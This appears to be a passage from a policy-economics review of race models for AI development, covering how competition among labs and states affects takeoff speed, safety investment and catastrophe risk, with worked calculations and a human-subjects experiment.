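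The two kinds of delay also call for different remedies. A firm that has stopped usually wants its rival to know, since it gains if the rival stops too, so it has good reason to invite inspectors in. A firm that has secretly sped up wants to hide it, so the firms would have to agree to inspections before either sped up.

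## What one more month is worth to a racing developer

Gan's model measures time in months, whereas Fudenberg and Koh leave the length of a unit of time unspecified. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three AI companies, or labs, race during this period. Each lab receives its payoff at the end, provided that none of the three has caused a catastrophe. The model excludes income earned before then.

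In a worked example, *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this set of proposals for regulation in August 2026.

### How long a slower lab takes

Each lab divides its *compute* (its chips and the data centres that run them) among customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers.

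Compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Better models also speed up research by a factor of ten over the whole takeoff.

If a lab devotes a constant share *x* of its compute to capability research, Gan's assumptions give a takeoff of

T = 12 × log₂[1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)] months.

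The formula uses 12 because compute quadruples in 12 months, which doubles the speed of research. The 1.83 is 2^1.5 − 1, which makes the formula give 18 months when *x* is 0.5. The tenfold speed-up from better models cancels out, because a slow lab passes through the same levels of capability as a fast one.

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent multiplies 1.83 by √2, which gives 2.59. The takeoff then lasts 12 × log₂(3.59), or 22.1 months. Half the compute still gives 71 per cent of the speed at any given date, and compute keeps growing during the delay. Without that growth, the takeoff would last 25.5 months. To delay the finish by a year, the labs would have to cut their research share to 7.7 per cent.

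Other restrictions can also cause less delay than one might expect. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. The wait delayed superintelligence in the model by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

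### Why slowing down can raise the risk

Gan separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from having a capable model in operation, and it accumulates with every month that the model is in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. At any moment, the total hazard is

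e^(−S) × (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. With 5 per cent of compute in safety research, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard of any given model about every eight months.

Slowing the takeoff leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard, so it reduces risk only if safety knowledge grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state hazard is 0.5 per cent a month and the steps add 30 percentage points of hazard in total. If safety knowledge does not grow, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent in a 12-month takeoff and 34 per cent in a 24-month one. If safety research halves the hazard every eight months, the chance is 20 per cent in the 12-month takeoff and 16 per cent in the 24-month one.

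The *value of a month* is how much one more month of takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards over the whole period. At a research share of 50 per cent, an extra month adds about 2.6 percentage points to the cumulative hazard through longer exposure and removes about 10.8 through better safety knowledge. The net reduction is about 8.25 points, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 27 per cent. If safety research produced nothing, the value of a month would be negative at every research share, and neither the labs nor a regulator acting for them would want to slow down.

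The table shows what happens when all three labs choose the same share.

| Research share | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe | Value of one more month (percentage points of hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 75% | 8.25 |
| 25% | 22 | 66% | 6.8 |
| 11% | 28 | 53% | 5.0 |
| 3.1% | 37 | 33% | 2.75 |
| 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 0.25 |

Each further month is worth less, because after years of safety research there is little hazard left to remove.

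When the research share falls from 50 to 25 per cent, about 3.7 of the 4.1 extra months come before the labs are halfway to the final level of capability. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness of any rule that fixes the research share, since smarter AIs could make later months much more useful for safety work. In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it takes place, so the table may overstate the value of the early months if later research is more productive.

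### What a racing lab gains from a month

The labs compete for a commercial prize, but finishing first does not guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.078. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three finish together. Winning depends much less sharply on the lead than in Han and colleagues' model, where a lead of half a step secures the whole prize.

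The prize is worth three times what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. When the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize makes up half of its expected payoff. Finishing a month sooner than its rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 per cent and its expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. Getting paid a month earlier adds another 0.25 per cent, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so a month saved is worth 2.75 per cent of the expected payoff.

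The lab weighs this gain against the danger it creates. Each lab's models account for a third of the industry's hazard. When a month is worth 8.25 points, a lab that saves a month adds only 2.75 points to the hazard. The added hazard threatens all three labs, but the lab that hurries considers only its own loss. Its gain and loss are then equal, so it has no reason to speed up or slow down. This is the racing equilibrium, which occurs at a research share of 50 per cent.

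A common rule that changes all three shares together leaves every lab's chance of winning at one third. The labs then gain only the 0.25 per cent from earlier payment, which they must weigh against the hazard to all of them. They do best to slow down until another month would remove less than 0.25 percentage points of hazard. They reach that point at a research share of 0.06 per cent, where the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6 per cent. If every lab also had to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety research, the best common rule would lower the probability to 4.1 per cent.

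The 69-month figure does not depend much on the discount rate. At 9 per cent a year instead of 3, the common rule would still lengthen the takeoff to 55 months, with a 12 per cent probability of catastrophe.

A more doubtful assumption is that compute keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, which would multiply it about 2,900 times. The rule also doesn't account for rivals who aren't bound by it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the common rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

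Lifland (2026) similarly concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. This gives Gan's result little independent support, because Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's main inputs.

### Splitting the incentive to hurry

Racing labs stop slowing down at 8.25 points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of these, the hazard to other labs that each lab ignores for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. On this measure, the contest accounts for 94 per cent of the 8-point difference between racing and a common rule.

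Its share of the difference in *risk* is less clear. The table shows the probability of catastrophe with and without each of the two forces. The figures in brackets show how much a month must be worth for labs to stop slowing down.

| | Labs compete for the prize | Speed does not affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts only its own loss | 75% (8.25) | 12% (0.75) |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 33% (2.75) | 6% (0.25) |

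A common rule lowers the probability by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on whether that happens first or second. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction. If the labs first count all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then contributes only 39 per cent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

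The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage acts as if every private gain from speed, including the gain from better odds, were three times as large. The contest alone would support a research share of only 3.1 per cent, and the neglect alone only 0.33 per cent. So 91 per cent fairly describes how much would change if only the contest disappeared, but it does not mean that the neglect causes only 9 per cent of the danger.

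In Gan's model, both forces disappear if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all the labs' research advances one shared frontier with one hazard. The labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Any delay in publishing brings back part of the contest, and foreign rivals could also use the findings.

Better safety research, by contrast, makes racing labs go faster. If each month of safety research produced 25 per cent more knowledge and the labs kept to their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the labs' extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

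### How much is assumed

The AI Futures Project gave its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast the takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The model is therefore built so that three racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk. It adds an account of the incentives the labs would need to race like that, and of how they would behave if those incentives changed. The contest's 94 per cent share also follows largely from this choice. Discounting and uncounted hazard explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 points, and the fit attributes the rest to the contest.

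The most important assumption may be how much a month of safety research achieves. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. The value of 0.086 a month comes from another number in the worked example. The AI Futures Project supposed that outside assessors who limited each company's risk could reduce the overall risk from 75 to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan applies the 40 per cent to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff during which safety research continues and compute stops growing. If such a pause left the risk above about 49 per cent, a research share of 50 per cent would not be an equilibrium at any strength of contest.

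Gan also repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent. The value of a month at the racing share falls from 8.25 to 1.7 points, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest now closes 69 per cent of the gap if done first and 20 per cent if done second. The average is 44 per cent, so uncounted hazard accounts for more of the gap on average.

If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and uncounted hazard alone would push the labs past a 50 per cent research share, so the contest isn't needed to explain it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they probably understate the full-speed risk, but a reader who accepts them has little reason to attribute most of the danger to the contest.

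### Shorter and longer takeoffs

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the length of the takeoff have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster. These forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, according to the project's mid-2026 update.

In an appendix table, Gan varies the full-speed length from 9 to 36 months, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 per cent and the strength of the contest at its original value. "Full speed" means a research share of 50 per cent, so labs that choose a higher share finish sooner than the full-speed length.

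| Takeoff at full speed (months) | Research share when labs race | Takeoff when labs race (months) | Risk when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule (months) | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 7.0 | 77% | 63 | 9.8% |
| 12 | 95% | 9.4 | 79% | 65 | 7.9% |
| 18 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 69 | 5.8% |
| 24 | 37% | 26.0 | 70% | 74 | 4.8% |
| 36 | 33% | 39.2 | 66% | 84 | 3.8% |

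Labs race harder when the takeoff is short. In the 9- and 12-month cases, they put everything except the fixed 5 per cent for safety into capability research and leave nothing for customers. Han and colleagues also found that short races favour unsafe development, but in their model this is because the prize per step is larger. Here the prize is the same at every length, but squeezing a 75 per cent risk into fewer months makes each month with a capable model more dangerous, so a lab avoids more risk from exposure by hurrying. With a 9-month takeoff, an extra month at a 50 per cent research share adds 6.4 points of hazard through exposure, compared with 2.6 in the 18-month case. The benefit from safety knowledge is nearly the same in both cases, at 11.0 and 10.8 points.

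Because of the same effect, the original fit fails for short takeoffs. Gan tried to adjust the strength of the contest at each takeoff length so that racing labs would again choose a 50 per cent research share, but no value worked below about 13 months. With a 9-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 per cent and falls beyond it. The faster a lab already goes, the less hazard it adds by speeding up. A lab whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as it could, so 50 per cent would be worse than any share close to it.

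This is a serious limitation, because some of the forecasters who inspired the scenario expect a takeoff of about 9 months. Their forecasts are consistent with the model but not with its central case, in which labs race at a steady, intermediate pace. The finding that short takeoffs encourage haste also depends on keeping the total risk at 75 per cent whatever the takeoff's length. If the risk per month were fixed instead, a shorter takeoff would carry less total risk, and the extra reason to hurry would disappear.

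### More labs

In Gan's model, cutting the number of labs from three to two lowers the research share from 50 to 11 per cent and the risk from 75 to 53 per cent. Having four labs raises the share to its limit of 95 per cent and the risk to 81 per cent. Each extra lab adds a rival from which to win the prize and reduces the part of the industry's hazard that any one lab controls.

These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs race slightly less hard with four or five competitors than with three, because the prize is then a smaller part of the industry's total value. The overall risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because something can go wrong at more labs.

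Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more danger, but for a different reason. Each of Gan's labs has its own compute and a fixed safety share. In their model, firms draw on a fixed pool of resources, and the industry moves more of it from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Wioletta Dziuda explains why firms keep racing past the critical size, where reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A disaster caused by a rival would hit a firm even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win. The labs in Gan's model never face this choice, because the worst they can do is end up with nothing.

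Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also increase the danger if the number of firms is above the critical size, but with fewer firms they can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three serious competitors, if that is below the critical size.

The two models differ in how much one careful firm can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to being slower and safer leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond only weakly. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is 27 per cent of the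 reduction that a common rule would achieve.

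## Steps left and who is ahead

In Gan's model, as in Han and colleagues', labs choose once for the whole race. Real developers can change course when they fall behind or when only one step remains. Patent-race models from the 1980s show how such changes work.

### When a head start ends the race

In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of making a discovery at any moment depends on how much research it has already done. Research costs the same amount each day, and the patent is valuable enough to justify pursuing the discovery if one firm does so, but not if two compete until one succeeds. If firm A starts a day before firm B, B gives up immediately, even though it could still have won by luck.

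As a firm gains experience, its prospects improve until it would stay in the race even against a rival that never quits. Firm A reaches this point a day before firm B, and B then quits because it would lose money by continuing. Both firms can foresee this, so B has no reason to spend anything earlier. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

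The argument fails if B can overtake A. Suppose the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on a patentable design. B may finish this first stage before A by luck, and A may then quit instead. This chance may make it worthwhile for B to compete for part or even all of the first stage, depending on the costs and the odds.

A delay in learning about a rival's moves can also keep both firms in the race. In another version, each firm chooses in each period whether to stand still, advance one step or advance two, and sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Two steps in one period cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 12.

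- If the firms are level with eight steps left, both go at full speed for four periods. Each spends 48 for an even chance of winning 100. A firm with no rival would take eight periods and spend 32.
- If the leader has one step left and its rival has two, the rival can only tie, and only if the leader goes slowly. Neither can afford to be predictable. The leader goes fast 76 per cent of the time, while the rival gives up 84 per cent of the time and otherwise goes fast.
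- A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows down.

If news arrives twice as fast, a firm competes only when it is at most half a step behind. A lagging firm has hope here because progress is secret, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Where effort peaks

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modeled a race in which luck affects progress throughout. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

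A small example shows why. Two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win a given number of steps. They compete for one step at a time, and each developer's chance of winning a step equals its share of their combined spending on that step. A developer that spends 30 against a rival's 10 therefore has a 75 per cent chance of winning the step. Neither gets its money back. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, solve the two-step version by working backwards from the finish.

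If winning a step is worth *V* to one developer and *W* to the other, the first spends V²W/(V + W)² and the second spends VW²/(V + W)².

When each side has one step left, winning is worth 100 to both, so each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25.

Suppose the leader needs one more step to finish and the laggard needs two. The leader gets 100 if it wins this step. If it loses, the two developers are level, which is worth 25 to it, so winning the step is worth 75. If the laggard wins, it draws level, and if it loses, it gets nothing, so winning is worth 25 to it. The leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7. After subtracting this spending, the leader expects to gain 67.2 and the laggard 1.6.

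When each competitor has two steps left, the winner of the next step moves into the position worth 67.2 and the loser into the one worth 1.6. Winning is therefore worth 65.6 to both, and each spends 16.4.

The table extends the calculation to three steps.

| Steps left: leader | Steps left: laggard | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
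| 1 | 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 11.9 | 2.7 | 14.6 | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 34.9 | 50% |

Effort peaks when the developers are tied with one step left. It is also high at the start, because the developer that wins the first step goes on to win the prize 88 per cent of the time in a two-step race and 90 per cent in a three-step one. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, also found in a laboratory experiment that average effort was highest when players were tied.

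The final peak in effort depends on a fixed finishing line. Harris and Vickers' main model is a *tug-of-war*, in which a developer wins by getting a certain distance ahead of its rival. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, solve a version in which total effort falls as either side nears victory, although the laggard never gives up completely. Two rivals cannot both be close to winning a tug-of-war, so it has no final peak. A race to build a particular technology can have one, but a struggle for lasting dominance of a market may not.

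### If effort means skipping tests

None of these models includes safety. If developers skip tests when they try harder to win, the danger should be greatest when rivals are level, especially near the finish. A developer with a clear lead could be careful with less risk of losing. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes an earlier model in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

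Laggards may still cut safety corners. Effort in these models costs money, which a developer loses whether it wins or not. Skipping a test may require no spending at first, but it puts at risk whatever the developer stood to gain, and a laggard stands to gain very little.

Suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard two, and either can skip a test at no cost, but with a 10 per cent chance that the resulting fault wipes out everything it would have gained. Before the cost of this step's effort, the leader's position is worth 81 and the laggard's 6. If spending stays the same, the leader should skip the test only if doing so raises its chance of winning the step by at least 12 percentage points, while the laggard needs an increase of only 3 points. The race can therefore encourage a laggard to take risks even while discouraging it from spending money.

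### Safety against capability

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The *enmity*, *e*, measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

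Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.0 and 0.7, and enmity is 0.6. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.5. The laggard could match this score by lowering its safety to 0.2, but it would have only a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.4. Both options are worth 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting its safety further.

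In general, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap in this example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the risk of disaster would rise from 50 to 83 per cent. If it were 0.6, the leader could be completely safe.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose the winner must give away half the prize, and the teams value a donated prize at 60 per cent of one they keep. Enmity of 0.6 then works like enmity of 0.375, and the leader raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8.

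Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill usually matters more than skipped precautions. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all capabilities |
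|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capability. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from a close contest between the top two. If capability matters a great deal, secrecy is safer, because all the teams being weak is much less likely than the top two being close. With low enmity and a low maximum capability, openness can be safer, as in the second row.

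More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, at least one team is likely to be strong enough to win safely. With a maximum capability of 10 and enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the result partly a matter of luck. Two states again trade capability against safety, but a state's probability of winning is

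1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

Here, e is the mathematical constant, the lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 20. As *m* rises without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

When two equally capable states know each other's capabilities, their payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2 / (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The table compares such a tie with a race in which one state's capability is 0.5 higher, with enmity set at 0.9 in both cases. The table's figures come from solving the model's equilibrium conditions and do not appear in the paper.

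| Decisiveness (m) | Tied: safety of each | Tied: risk of disaster | Unequal: leader's safety | Unequal: laggard's safety | Unequal: risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 54% |

In the two more decisive races, a gap makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions. At a decisiveness of 2, a gap makes the race slightly more dangerous. Two equal states would both be fully safe, but a state that is behind skimps a little on safety and still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

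Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race less intense or more so. States that find they are far apart may compete less, while states that find they are level may abandon most of their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Openness need not add much risk, though. With the same capabilities and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of 49.5 per cent under both openness and secrecy.

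Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as research nears its end and fewer steps remain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States then greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, although some physicists still feared it could ignite the atmosphere.

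Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a state that wrongly believes it is behind may speed up, but it is weak evidence about safety, because the United States responded by building more missiles.

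So far, only the winner's precautions have mattered. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state benefits less from its own care and so takes less. Safety can fall by 45 per cent when neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both states contribute equally to the danger.

### Deploying now or learning first

Both of these models give each team a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states decide in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Knowledge has three levels, and each period a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works.

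A state at the middle level can deploy its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at the bottom level has only a weak version that it barely understands. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the enmity, which is less than 1.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state that deploys the best version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a middle-level state that deploys the weaker version has a 1 per cent chance. If an attempt with the weaker version ends the race 14 per cent of the time, whichever state makes it, a middle-level state wins 13 per cent of the time. A bottom-level state wins only 3 per cent of the time, because the weaker version is the best it can build and so carries the 11 per cent risk of disaster.

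Two states tied at the middle level have an even chance of winning if both wait, so each expects to lose *e*/2. A state that deploys the weaker version has a 13 per cent chance of avoiding that loss and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if 0.14 × *e* is greater than 0.02, which requires enmity (*e*) to be above 0.14.

A laggard at the bottom level faces much worse odds. If waiting meant certain defeat, it would gamble only if 0.14 × *e* exceeded 0.11, which requires enmity above 0.79. This threshold is approximate because the laggard might catch up and the leader might cause a disaster first.

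At moderate enmity, a tie is more dangerous than a gap because tied states deploy early while a laggard waits. At high enmity, a gap is more dangerous because the laggard deploys a technology with an 11 per cent chance of disaster, when it could use a version with a 1 per cent chance if it caught up. The leader may also take more risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Safer technology can increase the overall risk here too. In another example, with enmity of 0.3, neither a leader nor a laggard deploys early if the most powerful version has a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, but both deploy the most powerful version they have if that risk is below about 17 per cent. A partial improvement from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely.

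Stafford and colleagues look only at the least dangerous equilibrium for each set of parameter values, so actual states could end up in a more dangerous one. They also assume that a laggard's chance of success when it deploys does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. They expect that a race would work quite differently if it ended when the laggard gave up.

### Does the leader or the laggard cut more corners?

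| Model | Cost of going faster | Can the laggard win from behind? | Who pushes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Vickers (1987) | Effort, whether or not it wins | Yes, with luck | Leader |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known | Disaster risk if it wins | No | Laggard, but the leader wins and so determines the risk |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, capabilities known | Disaster risk if it wins | Yes, with luck | Laggard |
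| Stafford and colleagues | Disaster risk when it deploys | Yes, at any distance | Laggard if enmity is high and its technology works well enough |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether going faster hurts a developer even if it loses the race. Money spent on research is gone either way, so a laggard with poor prospects spends less. The risk from a skipped test matters mainly to a developer that might otherwise have won, so it deters the leader more. A laggard might therefore buy fewer chips than the leader and also test its models less. The reduced testing would fit Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that people skip safety more often when they fall behind.

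How much safety a laggard gives up depends on whether causing a disaster would be worse for it than losing the race. With enmity of 1, the two are equally bad. A laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model would then give up all its precautions to match the leader's score, and one in the Stafford example would deploy at once. With lower enmity, a disaster would be worse than defeat, so the laggard is more careful. The same applies when the damage falls only on the firm that causes it. A battery firm whose only asset is its place in the race loses no more from a fire than from coming second, but one with other profitable products could lose those as well.

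## What people, language models and scientists do in races

Theories about leaders and laggards disagree partly because they assume different costs of going faster. An experiment can set that cost and record what players choose. In the experiment closest to Han and colleagues' model, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play rival companies in a race.

### Pairs of people in a short race

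In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development and unsafe development, which was 1.5 times as fast and paid 1.4 units more. A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The instructions gave the average as ten, a mistake that Fernández Domingos and Han noticed only when they analysed the data. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

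Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback. Their risk rose in proportion to how often they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Throughout the race, players could see each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules. The main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

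### The predictions that failed

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected unsafe play to depend on a person's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles.

Neither prediction held. Participants chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, though with about 240 people in this comparison, the true difference could still be about 6 percentage points in either direction. The choice of gamble was almost unrelated to unsafe play, with a correlation of −0.015 in the reanalysis by Pham and colleagues.

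Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this group, at 64 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions. The groups also differed in other ways, because the experiment ran each risk level on different dates. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The regressions adjust for nationality, but the evidence that people respond to the level of risk at all remains fairly weak.

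### The experiment and the three zones

A prize of 100 over about nine rounds is worth 11 units per round, compared with a market of 4. This makes the race short, though much less extreme than the 100-step race. With a speed advantage of 1.5, each of the three risk levels falls in a different zone, whether the boundaries come from the prize-only formulas (33 and 78 per cent) or from the total payoffs in this game (13 and 66 per cent).

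The table compares the choices people made with the predictions of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model at its main setting, as Pham and colleagues report them. The last column is a rough calculation that appears in neither paper. It ignores ties and assumes that winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, the average gap Pham and colleagues found. If both players always chose the safe option, the pair would expect to earn 118 units.

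| Maximum risk | Zone | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play observed | Pair's expected earnings at the observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 99% | 64% | 121 |
| 60% | Dilemma | 98% | 56% | 84 |
| 90% | Compliance | 2% | 56% | 62 |

At a risk of 60 per cent, the dilemma cost these players more than a quarter of their possible earnings. But the compliance zone did not appear. At a risk of 90 per cent, where the model predicts almost everyone to act safely, players were unsafe as often as at 60 per cent and lost nearly half of their possible earnings.

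The model did poorly at predicting what people do in their first race. The experiment is a weaker test of selection by imitation, because each person played only one race and never saw how other pairs had fared, so nobody could copy a more successful player. A population that played hundreds of races might still settle on safety at 90 per cent, though the experiment gives no evidence that it would.

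Fernández Domingos and Han brought their model closer to the data by making imitation much weaker and random experimentation more common. In the best-fitting version, a player has a 52.5 per cent probability of copying someone who earned 10 units more, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model with so much noise will predict a moderate amount of unsafe play at any level of risk, so its agreement with the data is weak evidence that the incentives work as the theory claims.

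### What went with unsafe play

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns with a logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe choice. The table gives the main coefficients from the fullest version of their regression. The last column converts each coefficient into the probability of an unsafe choice for a player who would otherwise make one half the time.

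| Circumstance | Coefficient | Standard error | Chance of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 | 0.192 | 65% |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.149 | 43% |
| The player's first choice was unsafe | 0.217 | 0.116 | 55% |
| The player's own last choice was unsafe | −0.193 | 0.192 | 45% |

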